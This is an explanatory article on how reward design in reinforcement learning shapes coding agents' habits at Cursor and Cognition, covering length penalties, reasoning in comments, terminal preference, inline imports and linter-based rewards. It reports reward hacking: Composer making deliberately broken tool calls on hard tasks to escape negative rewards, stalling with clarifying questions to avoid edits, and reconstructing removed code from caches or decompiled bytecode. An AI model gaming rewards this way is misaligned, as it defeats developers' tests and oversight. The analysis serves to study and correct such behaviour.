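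The length penalty may have encouraged reasoning in comments, but this is an inference from the formula. An agent usually writes code by passing it to an editing tool, so comments probably count as tool-calling tokens, while ordinary reasoning counts as thinking tokens. Cursor weights the two separately and doesn't publish the weights. If thinking tokens are weighted more heavily, the agent can lower its penalty by moving some of its reasoning into comments.

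Suppose 1,000 thinking tokens add one unit to $x$ and 1,000 tool-calling tokens add half a unit. Then 2,000 tokens of reasoning add two units as thinking but only one as comments. If the rest of the rollout adds three units, moving the reasoning into comments lowers the penalty in the earlier example from about 2.9 to 2.5. With equal weights, the move would not lower the penalty, and could raise it if the agent later reread the file.

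Reasoning in comments could also have spread without the length penalty. Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning before an answer, and reasoning in a comment above the code may help just as much. Rollouts with such comments would then pass more tests, so a test-based reward would reinforce the comments.

Comments may also have served as memory. On long tasks, Composer 2 summarises its work when it runs short of context space, then continues from the summary. It loses any reasoning the summary leaves out, but it can reread comments because they stay in the file.

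The habit of writing reasoning into comments may also have come from the reward for coding style, which may have favoured well-commented code, or from the starting model, which may already have had the habit. Cursor says the model "would start to" leave these comments, which suggests that the habit grew during reinforcement learning, but we can't tell by how much without rates from before and after.

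Cursor could test the first explanation by training two copies of the model, one with the original penalty weights and one that penalizes thinking and tool-calling tokens equally. If the comments grew just as long in both, the unequal weights would not be the cause. A third copy trained without a length penalty would show whether the penalty matters at all.

The length penalty may also explain the terminal habit. One shell command can search for a function, change a line and run the tests, which might otherwise take three tool calls over three turns. Calls and turns both count towards $x$, so combining the steps lowers the penalty. Parallel calls save turns too, but they don't reduce the number of calls, and they don't work when one step needs the result of another.

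Failed tool calls may also have pushed the agent towards the terminal. Cursor sometimes checks the arguments of tool calls more strictly in training than in the product, to encourage more precise behaviour. If calls to the editing tool often failed these checks, while the terminal accepted almost any command, training would have favoured the terminal even without a length penalty.

Either advantage could lead an agent that prefers one tool to use it almost exclusively. As the agent uses other tools less, training includes fewer examples of them working well, and ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble reversing the habit.

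### How Cursor responded

Cursor watches for new behaviours during training and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. In its technical report, it gives the long comments and the terminal habit as examples, but doesn't describe the rewards it used against them or report how common either habit was before and after. The report therefore doesn't establish what caused the habits or whether any correction worked.

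Cursor has an evaluation that could help detect reasoning written into comments, because it uses rubrics to grade the quality of code and comments. The company also runs other tests of behaviour, including one that checks whether the model avoids editing code when a user only asks a question. It hasn't published Composer 2's scores on any of these. It does publish accuracy on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' own work, where Composer 2 reached 61.3% and Composer 1.5 reached 44.2%, but a model could earn the same accuracy with pages of reasoning in its comments.

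Cursor also found that training improved both the model's average result and its best result from several attempts. For Composer 2, this counts against some researchers' worry that reinforcement learning narrows a model to a few reliable solutions. A model can find varied solutions through the terminal alone, so the finding isn't evidence about tool use.

The company has been more open about two habits that appeared when it trained Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can produce an updated model about every five hours. At first, the company discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

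Suppose a satisfied user gives a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied user gives −1. On a task that the agent completes 20% of the time, a valid attempt gets an average reward of −0.6. The agent can avoid that penalty by making a broken call, because the example is then discarded. On a task that it completes 80% of the time, a valid attempt averages 0.6, so a broken call would lower its expected reward. That explains why the habit appeared on the hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed it by counting broken calls as negative examples.

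The other habit was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to start editing. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

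These cases are better evidence of reward artifacts than the comments or the terminal habit, because the developers identified a specific gap in the reward and changed the reward to address it. They didn't publish a controlled comparison, so other changes between updates could have contributed. Still, in both cases Composer moved towards actions that the reward failed to penalize. Moving reasoning into comments, where it may be penalized less, would fit that pattern. This makes the explanation more plausible, though Cursor hasn't confirmed it.

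### Correcting a single message in Composer 2.5

A penalty at the end of a rollout is a crude way to correct one bad comment, because it applies to every token in the rollout. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that working out which steps to credit or blame gets harder as rollouts get longer, and a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Cursor introduced a more targeted method in Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026 according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). When a message in the rollout could have been better, Cursor writes a short hint about the improvement, inserts it into the context at that point, and calculates the model's next-token probabilities with the hint. The model with the hint acts as a teacher, and an extra training term moves the probabilities of the same model without the hint towards the teacher's,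 for that turn only. The reward for the whole rollout still applies.

In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects its final reward. A hint listing the available tools makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. Training the model to reproduce that change without the hint corrects the mistake where it happened.

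The same method could be used on comments. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of starting a long comment, but only a 2% chance when a hint tells it to keep its reasoning out of the code. Training would move the 30% towards 2%. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication, but doesn't say whether it targeted comments.

The method might also undo a collapse that a penalty can't. If every rollout uses only the terminal, a fixed penalty for doing so lowers every reward equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. A hint can make another tool more likely even when no rollout has used that tool.

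Text also carries more information than a number. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes this argument about training and optimisation in general. It reports that a method using written feedback beat specialised reinforcement learning in molecular design and prompt optimisation, but those results don't show that hints improve coding style.

Hints work only if the model can already do better when told, and something has to find the right message and write good advice. Training on bad advice will teach the model to follow it even when the hint is absent. Better behaviour in Composer 2.5 can't be credited to the hints alone, because Cursor hasn't published a comparison with and without text feedback, and it changed other things at the same time, including using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

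In some synthetic tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working codebase and rewarded the agent for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python type-checking cache. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor found these reward hacks with monitoring agents.

Cursor doesn't appear to have published another technical report that describes its rewards in this much detail. It has since trained models jointly with SpaceXAI. For one of them, Grok 4.7, Cursor used a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. In rollouts that long, it is even harder to tell from a deduction at the end which comment or tool call caused it.

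## Cognition's SWE models: shell commands, overthinking and a length penalty

Cognition saw one of its own models develop the same preference for the terminal as Composer 2, and offered an explanation, which Cursor never did. The company has released a series of coding models called SWE, short for software engineering. Its announcements describe some of the models' bad habits as well as their scores, so outsiders can follow those habits as the training changed. Measurements below are Cognition's own unless another source is named.

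| Model | Released | Starting model | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.5 | October 2025 | An open-source model | None mentioned |
| SWE-1.6 Preview | March 2026 | Same as SWE-1.5 | None mentioned |
| SWE-1.6 | April 2026 | Same as SWE-1.5 | Introduced |
| SWE-1.7 | July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 | A new, "alternating" form |
| SWE-2 | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | A separate linear penalty for each effort level |

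The first three models share a starting model, so differences among them can't come from pretraining. SWE-1.7 and later models don't use that starting model.

### SWE-1.5 and try-catch blocks

Teo, Jha and colleagues argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that a model rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write good code, and so writes verbose code with too many try-catch blocks. They therefore graded training tasks with tests for correctness, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that used a web browser to check whether product features worked. Many tasks used all three. Human experts also looked for ways to trick the graders, which exposed many gaps in the tests.

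A developer partly agrees with Goedecke's guess about silent fallbacks, but makes a weaker claim. A missing incentive explains why a habit from pretraining would survive reinforcement learning, but not why it would grow.

A shorter product announcement, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), promises "fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks" and less verbose output. It gives no figures and doesn't name the model SWE-1.5 is compared with. Teo and colleagues are more cautious. They trained SWE-1.5 on a relatively small scale and expected much stronger effects on code quality in later models. To show that the rubrics made a difference, Cognition could have trained the same starting model with tests alone and counted the unnecessary try-catch blocks in each model's code.

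### What more training did to the preview

For the next model, SWE-1.6, Cognition had about a hundred times as much computing power. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult tasks from varied codebases. They probably mean percentage points, because Aigazine gives the scores as 40.1% and 51.7%. The team read hundreds of the agents' attempts and confirmed that the training tasks and the benchmark had no repositories in common.

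The preview had lost some of SWE-1.5's bad habits. It no longer wrote unnecessary unit tests and documentation, and it explored the codebase before coding. But it also reasoned in loops, checked its own work excessively and took a large number of turns. It made tool calls one after another when it could have made them in parallel, and it waited for slow commands instead of running them in the background.

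Baronio and colleagues attribute these new habits to large-scale reinforcement learning. The models had the same starting model, which supports this explanation, but the researchers had also refined the training recipe and added many more training environments, so the reward may not be the whole explanation.

A reward without a length penalty could easily produce excessive checking. Suppose a second round of checks doubles the time a hard task takes and raises the chance of passing from 90% to 90.5%. The checks raise the average reward by 0.005 and the extra time isn't penalised, so training reinforces them. On an easy task that the agent almost always solves, the checks add practically nothing to the reward, but training doesn't discourage them either. An agent that picked up the habit on hard tasks could then apply it to a one-line fix. This fits the team's experience. They were pleased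 that the model thought harder and took more turns on difficult benchmark problems, but found that it overthought when they used it for their own work.

### Why the preview preferred the shell

The preview learned to search codebases with shell commands instead of the search tools that Cognition had given it. Baronio and colleagues explain that shell commands are more expressive and let the model solve the task faster. An agent investigating a pricing bug might write:

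```bash
grep -rl "apply_discount" src | xargs grep -n "tax" | head -40
```

This finds every file that mentions `apply_discount`, then prints up to 40 lines containing "tax" from those files. With a simple search tool, the agent would need at least two calls and would have to read the first result before making the second.

Complicated commands make it harder for the user to see what the agent is doing, and the user may have to approve each one. Baronio and colleagues describe users approving a command every 10 to 20 seconds over a very long task. At one every 15 seconds, half an hour of work needs 120 approvals, and the user can't switch to something else in the meantime. Presumably nobody approves commands during training, so the reward doesn't account for these interruptions.

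Their explanation is incomplete, because solving a task faster earns nothing extra if the reward depends only on the final code. Speed could still help indirectly. If rollouts have a time or length limit, an agent that searches quickly will finish more of them. An agent that takes fewer steps also has fewer chances to make a mistake. In either case, rollouts with shell searches would pass more often, and training would reinforce the habit.

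A length penalty was one possible cause of Composer 2's terminal habit. Cognition saw the same habit in the preview, and says it introduced its length penalty later, in the final SWE-1.6. A model can therefore come to prefer the terminal without a length penalty, though the penalty may still have strengthened that preference in Composer 2.

### The length penalty in SWE-1.6

After the preview, Cognition went back to the starting model and repeated the post-training, this time aiming for a model that was pleasant to use as well as capable. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that the new model loops far less, makes more parallel tool calls and relies more on its own tools than on the terminal. Its SWE-Bench Pro score is comparable to the preview's.

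Cognition calls the new length penalty "one contributing factor". It thinks the penalty directly reduces overthinking and looping, and indirectly encourages parallel calls. It reports the drop in terminal use separately and doesn't say how it achieved it. The penalty probably doesn't explain that drop, because shell commands tend to make rollouts shorter.

The best evidence about the penalty is an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component of a system to see its effect. Choudhury and colleagues report that with the penalty, the model solved tasks at a similar rate, its number of turns stayed flat over training, and its responses lengthened much more slowly than before. If the penalty was the only difference between the runs, many of the turns the model would otherwise have added were not helping it solve tasks.

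The ablation doesn't measure code quality. Suppose a codebase already has a function for reading dates, in a file the agent hasn't opened. An agent that looks for it uses two more turns and then writes one line, while an agent that doesn't look writes its own 15-line version. Both solve the task, but the length penalty favours the second agent, which leaves two date functions to maintain. The penalty could also improve code by discouraging agents from adding things nobody requested. We can't tell from the solve rate which effect is larger.

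The number of turns is also only a partial measure of effort. One turn can contain a single tool call or eight parallel ones, and a sentence of reasoning or several pages. The average could stay flat while the agent takes fewer turns on easy tasks and more on hard ones, as Cognition would want, or the reverse.

Cognition later published a score for SWE-1.6 on its own benchmark, FrontierCode, which grades code quality and whether the code is fit to merge, according to Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026). SWE-1.6 scored 9.4% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, and its successor, SWE-1.7, scored 42.3%. SWE-1.6 may simply have been a less capable model, since it also scored about half as much as SWE-1.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark, so the low FrontierCode score shouldn't be blamed on the length penalty. A FrontierCode score for the run without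 the penalty would be much more informative.

### SWE-1.7 still explored too much

In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe a length penalty meant to make output concise without sacrificing correctness. They list concise reasoning and careful exploration among the tendencies the model acquired in training. However, users complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

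Cognition says the exploration improved SWE-1.7's performance, which may be why the length penalty didn't eliminate it. A habit that helped on hard tasks could have carried over to simple ones, as with the preview's excessive checking.

### A price for each effort level in SWE-2

Users of SWE-2 can choose medium, high or max effort. Cognition trained all the levels in one run, with the reward

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

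where $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ is the price of that cost at effort level $e$. Extra work raises the average reward only if it adds more to the chance of success than it adds to the penalty:

$$\frac{dS}{dC} > \lambda_e$$

with $S$ now standing for the average success rate.

Suppose spending another dollar per task would raise the starting model's success rate by 10 percentage points at medium effort, but by only 2 points at max effort. If Cognition subtracted 0.10 from the reward for each dollar spent at both levels, the model would learn to do less work at max effort, and the two levels would become more alike. Cognition instead matches the penalty at each level to the slope of the starting model's curve of performance against cost, which here means 0.10 per dollar at medium and 0.02 at max. At the start of training, spending slightly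 more or less doesn't change the average reward at either level. To raise its reward, the model has to solve more tasks for the same money, or the same tasks for less.

Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 increases by less for each additional unit of effort as a rollout gets longer, while Cognition's penalty per unit stays the same throughout a rollout and depends on the effort level.

As written, the formula also applies the penalty to failed rollouts. If finishing a task would cost another $2, the added penalty in this example is 0.20 at medium effort, so an agent with less than a 20% chance of success would score higher on average by stopping. At max effort, the threshold is 4%. Stopping early may suit someone who wanted a cheap attempt, provided that the agent admits it stopped, but the formula doesn't reward that admission.

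Cognition wanted the penalty to reflect users' actual costs as directly as possible. But if $C$ counts only the expense of running the model, it leaves out users' time, so a shell command that someone has to stop and approve adds very little to the agent's penalty.

Cognition compared SWE-2 with SWE-1.7 on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Main, running each model three times per task:

| Model | Mean steps per run |
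|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 |
| SWE-2, medium effort | 53 |
| SWE-2, high effort | 80 |
| SWE-2, max effort | 98 |

SWE-2 at medium effort also made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for its predecessor. It scored higher and cost 81% less. Because FrontierCode grades quality, these results are better evidence than the SWE-1.6 ablation that an agent can take fewer steps without writing worse code.

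SWE-2's shorter exploration is weaker evidence about the penalty, because SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, a much larger model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, including training at different effort levels with token budgets. Kimi K3 may already have needed far fewer steps than SWE-1.7. Cognition attributes the shorter exploration to greater intelligence, which lets the model judge which parts of a codebase matter, and says only that it believes the cost penalties helped. Comparing the number of steps before and after Cognition's training, at the same effort level, would remove the difference between starting models.

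Some programmers also distrust results on a model developer's own benchmark. In mekpro's Hacker News thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, the commenter pants2 suspected that Cursor and Cognition each draw their training data and their benchmark from the same logs of users' sessions, and so overfit without intending to deceive anyone. Nobody in the thread offered evidence. If the suspicion is correct, SWE-2 could work less efficiently on unfamiliar codebases than on FrontierCode.

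### Keeping length stable

Besides the length penalty, the way Cognition calculates advantages affects length. Since SWE-1.6, the company has used a length-weighted average of the rewards. Suppose a rollout of 10,000 tokens passes and one of 50,000 tokens fails. With the ordinary average of 0.5, the update pushes up 10,000 tokens and pushes down 50,000, all with equal strength. Weighting each rollout by its length lowers the average to about 0.17, so the advantages become +0.83 and −0.17, and the total push up equals the total push down. Cognition reports that this makes training significantly more stable.

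Length remained a problem. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) says that swings in rollout length had often destabilised training, and that new algorithms to control them let the company train on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. On a benchmark of security exploits, SWE-2.1 kept finding more solutions the longer it worked, up to about six hours. A penalty strong enough to stop an agent from reading the whole codebase before a one-line fix could also stop it from finishing tasks that take hours.

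## Imports placed inside functions

A length penalty might encourage coding agents to put import statements inside functions, because doing so can save a separate edit at the top of the file. Some programmers complain that agents do this for no good reason, but nobody appears to have published evidence that a length penalty causes it.

### What an inline import does

Suppose an online shop keeps its order functions in `orders.py`, and an agent adds one that makes a QR code for a receipt:

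```python
def receipt_code(order):
    import qrcode

    return qrcode.make(order.url)
```

According to Python's *6.12 The import statement*, an import has two steps. Python finds the module and, if necessary, initialises it by running its top-level code. It then defines the module's name in the scope where the statement stands. Here that scope is the function, so no other function in the file can use `qrcode`. Python normally initialises a module only once per run of the program, so the import takes little time in later calls to `receipt_code`.

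*Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that a function's body runs only when the program calls the function. So if the server lacks the `qrcode` library, the shop starts normally, and the first customer who asks for a receipt gets an error. With the import at the top of the file, the shop would fail at start-up, when the person deploying it is probably watching. The owner may prefer a shop without QR codes to no shop at all, but that should be a deliberate choice.

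Inline imports also scatter a file's dependencies. Astral's *import-outside-top-level (PLC0415)*, a rule in a linter (a program that flags suspect code), gives this as one reason to keep imports at the top. Even a tool that checks dependencies has to search every function in `orders.py` to find them all.

### When a function is the right place

Placing an import inside a function can fix an error caused by a circular import. If `orders.py` imports `customers.py`, which imports a function from `orders.py`, Python may look for that function before it has finished loading the file that defines it. Moving one of the imports into a function postpones it until both files have loaded. Chen and Li confirmed 1,429 import bugs in the histories of 1,302 Python repositories, and 66.1% were circular imports. Postponing an import was the third most common repair.

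Inline imports also suit optional dependencies, such as a large machine-learning library that only one function needs.

The third use is to avoid a slow start. *The Import Tax* (2026) notes that command-line tools, test workers and other short-lived programs spend time loading their imports every time they start. Since Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, a programmer can instead write `lazy import qrcode` at the top of the file, which postpones loading until the library is first used. A missing library still causes an error only at that point, but the error message shows both the import and the line that needed it.

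Postponing imports can also break a program. *Reducing Cold-Start Latency in Serverless Applications via Dynamic Slicing* (2026) reports that making every eligible import lazy caused 15 of 29 applications to fail before returning a result. Those applications relied on modules loading in a particular order or on side effects of loading a module.

None of these reasons justifies the import in `receipt_code` if the shop always needs `qrcode` and the library loads quickly.

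### Evidence of the habit

*Unjustified Lazy Import*, a web page about this habit in AI-written code, collects audits of three Python projects. One audit found 101 inline imports across a codebase. Another found seven in a single server file, five of them importing the same module. The third found about 12, even though the agent's instructions allowed inline imports only to break real circular imports and required a comment on each. Other users have written similar instructions. In *python*, a published set of guidelines for agents, the programmer kissgyorgy (2026) labels the rule against imports inside functions "CRITICAL".

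The page says that human programmers use inline imports sparingly, but it offers no comparison. Some human-written code is full of them, including Python's standard library, which has thousands. Research on agents' code doesn't settle the question either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers commits containing 2,722 Python files, but it excludes import-related warnings because the linter can be unreliable about them.

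### The cost of a second edit

Suppose the agent has read only the middle of `orders.py`, and its editing tool replaces one passage of text per call. It can add the new function and the import together in one edit. To put the import at the top, it needs a second edit, and perhaps has to read the top of the file first. These token counts are invented but realistic:

| Where the import goes | Tool calls | Tokens the agent writes | Tokens the tools return |
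|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the function | 1 | 95 | 20 |
| At the top, which the agent has already read | 2 | 140 | 40 |
| At the top, which the agent still has to read | 3 | 170 | 440 |

All three versions produce the same QR code and pass the same tests. If developers deduct 0.001 from the reward for each tool call, the inline import earns 0.001 or 0.002 more.

That difference is small, but it might still affect training on tasks that every rollout solves, where rewards differ only because of length. Suppose the number of tool calls on such a task has a standard deviation of 10, and half the rollouts use an inline import that saves one call. After about 100 tasks with 16 rollouts each, the saving would be twice the typical difference due to chance. On short tasks with a standard deviation of 2, four tasks would be enough. A penalty like Cursor's, which is steepest at the start of a rollout,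 would strengthen the effect on short tasks. On tasks where some rollouts fail, differences in correctness would far outweigh the saving unless the penalty were much larger.

The saving also depends on the tools and the task. An agent that creates a new file can write the imports at the top without a separate edit. Some editing tools accept several changes in one call, so a second change adds only a few tokens.

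A length penalty also doesn't explain why the import goes inside the function. The agent could write `import qrcode` on the line above `def receipt_code` and still make only one edit. If the penalty is responsible, agents that add new functions should also leave module-level imports in the middle of files. The import has to go inside the function to save an edit only when the agent is changing the body of an existing function.

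A second edit could lower the reward even without a length penalty, because it might fail. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* says that most errors in coding agents occur when they edit files. If the edit that adds the top-level import fails and the agent doesn't notice, `receipt_code` will crash when a test calls it.

### Protection from a failed import

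An inline import can also reduce the number of tests that a broken import causes to fail. Suppose `orders.py` has 40 tests, two of which call `receipt_code`, and the training environment lacks `qrcode`. All 40 tests fail if the import is at the top of the file, because Python can't load `orders.py`, but only two fail if the import is inside the function.

The benefit depends on how developers turn test results into a reward:

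| Reward when the import fails | Import at the top | Import inside the function |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 only if every test passes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if every test passes, and no test calls the function | 0 | 1 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, the average gain is $f \times u$, as for a silent fallback, but here $f$ is the chance that the import fails and $u$ is the share of those failures where no test calls the function. If $f$ is 2% and $u$ is 20%, the gain is 0.004. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the gain in the shop example is $0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.019$.

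Models write imports that don't work. *No More Import Errors* (2026) describes a system that restricts a model's choice of tokens so that it can write only valid imports in tests. But an agent that runs the tests will usually notice when a whole file fails to load and fix the problem. Only failures that remain at the end of the rollout count towards $f$, so the real figure may be well below 2%.

Circular imports are a more plausible source of this pressure. They are common, and 97.6% of the project bugs that Chen and Li traced to module loading stopped or disrupted the program. An agent that causes a circular import can move the import into a function, pass the tests and receive the reward. That import is justified, but training may make the agent more likely to do the same where no cycle exists. One audit in *Unjustified Lazy Import* contains a similar suspicion, describing inline imports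 as a sign that the "AI dodged a circular import without understanding it."

The same audit found that agents also import standard modules such as `datetime` and `sys` inside functions, which this mechanism can't easily explain. These modules come with Python, so they are almost never missing, and they don't import the project's own files. A length penalty could explain these imports, because adding `datetime` at the top of a file also takes a second edit.

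### Explanations that don't need a reward

Pretraining is the simplest explanation. Besides the standard library, the pretraining data includes tutorials and answers to programming questions, and *Unjustified Lazy Import* attributes the habit to the many answers that recommend moving an import into a function to fix a circular import. Some teaching examples use inline imports for reasons unrelated to code quality. In *Import Best Practices?*, sterlinm asked why demos for Streamlit, a tool for building web apps, put their imports inside functions. A reply explained that the demo page would otherwise not show the imports to readers. A model's training data may include those demos without that explanation.

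A little evidence suggests that the habit can occur even when it saves no edits. *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks* (2025) reports a linter warning for an inline import in a program generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model was writing a new program, so it could have put the import at the top without a second edit. This is only one warning in one program, but it fits the pretraining explanation better than the length-penalty one.

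Agents may also use inline imports because they haven't read the top of the file. An agent that has read only lines 180 to 240 doesn't know whether `qrcode` is already imported, and importing it inside the function works either way. In a Cursor forum thread, *Apply to x function adding lots of imports*, a user reported that applying GPT-4o's suggestions to a function added many unnecessary imports inside it. Cursor may have caused this by applying the whole suggestion to the selected function. A length penalty could make inline imports more common by discouraging agents from reading the top of the file.

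Finally, agents imitate the code around them. *Unjustified Lazy Import* argues that after writing one inline import, a model is more likely to write others nearby, and cites files with 5 to 11 of them. But such clusters could also appear because several functions in a file need to avoid the same circular import.

These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Where unjustified inline imports should be most common |
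|---|---|
| Length penalty | Edits to existing files, especially on short tasks |
| Protection from failed imports | Imports of outside libraries and the project's own files |
| Pretraining examples | New files as well as edits, even before reinforcement learning |
| Partial view of the file | Files whose top the agent hasn't read |
| Imitation of nearby code | Files that already contain inline imports |

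Pretraining probably supplied the habit, but whether either reward mechanism then made it more common is unknown.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could train copies of the same starting model on the same tasks, with the same tests and harness, and apply a length penalty to only half of them. They would need several copies in each group because training runs differ by chance. All the copies would then attempt new tasks, and the researchers would count the unjustified inline imports in each group's code.

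A program can do most of the counting by parsing the code into a syntax tree, which records what each statement is and which function contains it. A text search for "import" would also match comments. *clawde*, a tool that moves inline imports to the top of the file, already searches syntax trees for them. It leaves an import in place if it is inside a `try` block, if it is there only for type checking, or if a `# noqa` comment tells linters to ignore it. The experiment would need stricter rules, because an agent could add a `try` block or a comment itself. The count could work like this:

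1. Parse each changed file before and after the rollout, and keep only the new imports inside functions.
2. Exclude imports used only for type checking, and libraries that the project lists as optional.
3. Move each remaining import to the top of its file and load the file. Exclude the import if this creates a circular import, but not if the module doesn't exist.
4. Exclude imports that take longer than a fixed time to load, such as 100 milliseconds, in programs that need to start quickly.

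Researchers should compare the share of new imports that are unjustified and inline, rather than the number, because a length penalty may also make agents write less code. If agents without the penalty added 1,000 imports, 100 of them unjustified and inline, and agents with it added 800, including 96, the number of such imports would have fallen but their share would have risen from 10% to 12%. With 1,000 new imports in each group, a rise from 10% to 13% would be about twice the difference that chance typically produces. In practice, researchers would need more imports than that, because imports from the same task or training run tend to resemble one another.

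If the share rises only with the penalty, researchers could use a third group to test whether the second edit is responsible. They would keep the penalty but exempt reading the top of a file and adding an import there. If inline imports remained just as common, the penalty would have to be increasing them in some other way.

A fourth group could test the effect of removing the protection from failed imports. Before running the tests, the grader would move every unjustified inline import to the top of its file. A broken import would then stop the file from loading, so the agent would gain no reward by placing it inside a function.

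Counting the same imports before reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit came from earlier training. The experiment wouldn't need a frontier model. Zhan and colleagues used models of 4 to 27 billion parameters to test how a reward affects over-editing, and models of that size could work here if they can edit existing projects with tools.

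## Rewards computed from the code: linters, complexity scores and edit size

A program that counts unjustified inline imports for an experiment could also run during training and deduct points for each one. Developers can penalize any pattern a program can find, such as unused variables, deeply nested conditions or unnecessary changes to working lines. These checks take little compute and give the same code the same score every time. But they miss any problem they weren't written to find, and an agent can sometimes improve its score without improving the code.

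### A quality score worth half the reward

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained language models on such quality metrics and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They combined existing tools with their own checks into one analyser for Python code, which takes less than a second per rollout. It looks for security flaws, slow loops, overly complex functions and missing documentation, as well as two faults related to the habits in earlier sections, unused imports and exception handlers that catch too much.

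Each problem the analyser finds has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for information only, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If $W$ is the sum of these weights, the quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

and the full reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

The format score checks that the model gives its answer as a single block of code, and the correctness score is the share of tests passed.

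These weights can put broken code ahead of working code:

| Program | Quality score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, no problems found | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fails every test, no problems found | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Passes every test, one medium problem | 0.29 | 0.64 |

A tidy function that always returns the wrong answer would score higher than a working one with a single medium problem. These weights violate Wu and colleagues' condition that no failing rollout may outscore a passing one.

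The formula also gives little reward for improving very bad code. Fixing a medium problem adds 0.36 to the reward if it is the only problem, but just 0.003 if $W$ starts at 20. Longer programs will tend to score lower, because they have more places for problems to occur and the formula doesn't divide $W$ by program length.

Robeyns and Aitchison found the standard benchmarks too simple to reveal differences in quality, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 200 Python problems with flawed starting code, an ideal solution and tests. They trained three small models with GRPO, and compared each with a control that had no quality term in its reward. On held-out problems, the results were:

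| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

They conclude that quality improved without loss of correctness. That is true of Qwen and Llama, but OLMo passed 29% fewer tests than its control. The change would still have raised OLMo's reward, because losing 0.088 in correctness lowers the reward by 0.026 and gaining 0.073 in quality raises it by 0.037. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

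To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models without saying which model wrote which. People preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which is good evidence that the score had some connection with what programmers value. However, the researchers asked only which snippet was of higher quality, so the annotators may have overlooked bugs. They may also have favoured type annotations, which the analyser rewards and which make code look more professional whether or not it works.

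One of the published examples contains a flaw that the analyser would probably miss. The function multiplies a list of numbers, and the quality-trained model's version returns 1 if its input isn't a list. Given the tuple `(2, 3)`, it returns 1, while the control's version returns 6. A check for overly broad exception handlers can't find this silent fallback because it doesn't use a handler.

### Linters with a smaller weight

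Later work gave automatic quality checks less influence. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, used Ruff, a popular Python linter, with these weights:

| Reward component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.7 |
| Ruff linter | 0.1 |
| Valid syntax | 0.1 |
| Similarity to a reference solution in how data moves through the program | 0.1 |

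If each component runs from 0 to 1, a program that fails the tests can earn at most 0.3 and one that passes earns at least 0.7, so a failing program always scores lower, however tidy it is.

They also apply the linter's deduction only to the tokens that caused the warning, instead of the whole rollout. The test result still affects all the code evenly, because a failed test doesn't show which token was wrong. They acknowledge that rewards calculated this way may have a length bias, which they leave for future work.

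They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 5,000 examples with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing several attempts at the same task. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem. They also trained the model to write programs for robots, replacing the unit tests with a simulator that had a weight of 0.8 in the reward. Out of 80 robot tasks, those ending in a Python error fell from 77 to 11, and those solved rose from 0 to 14.

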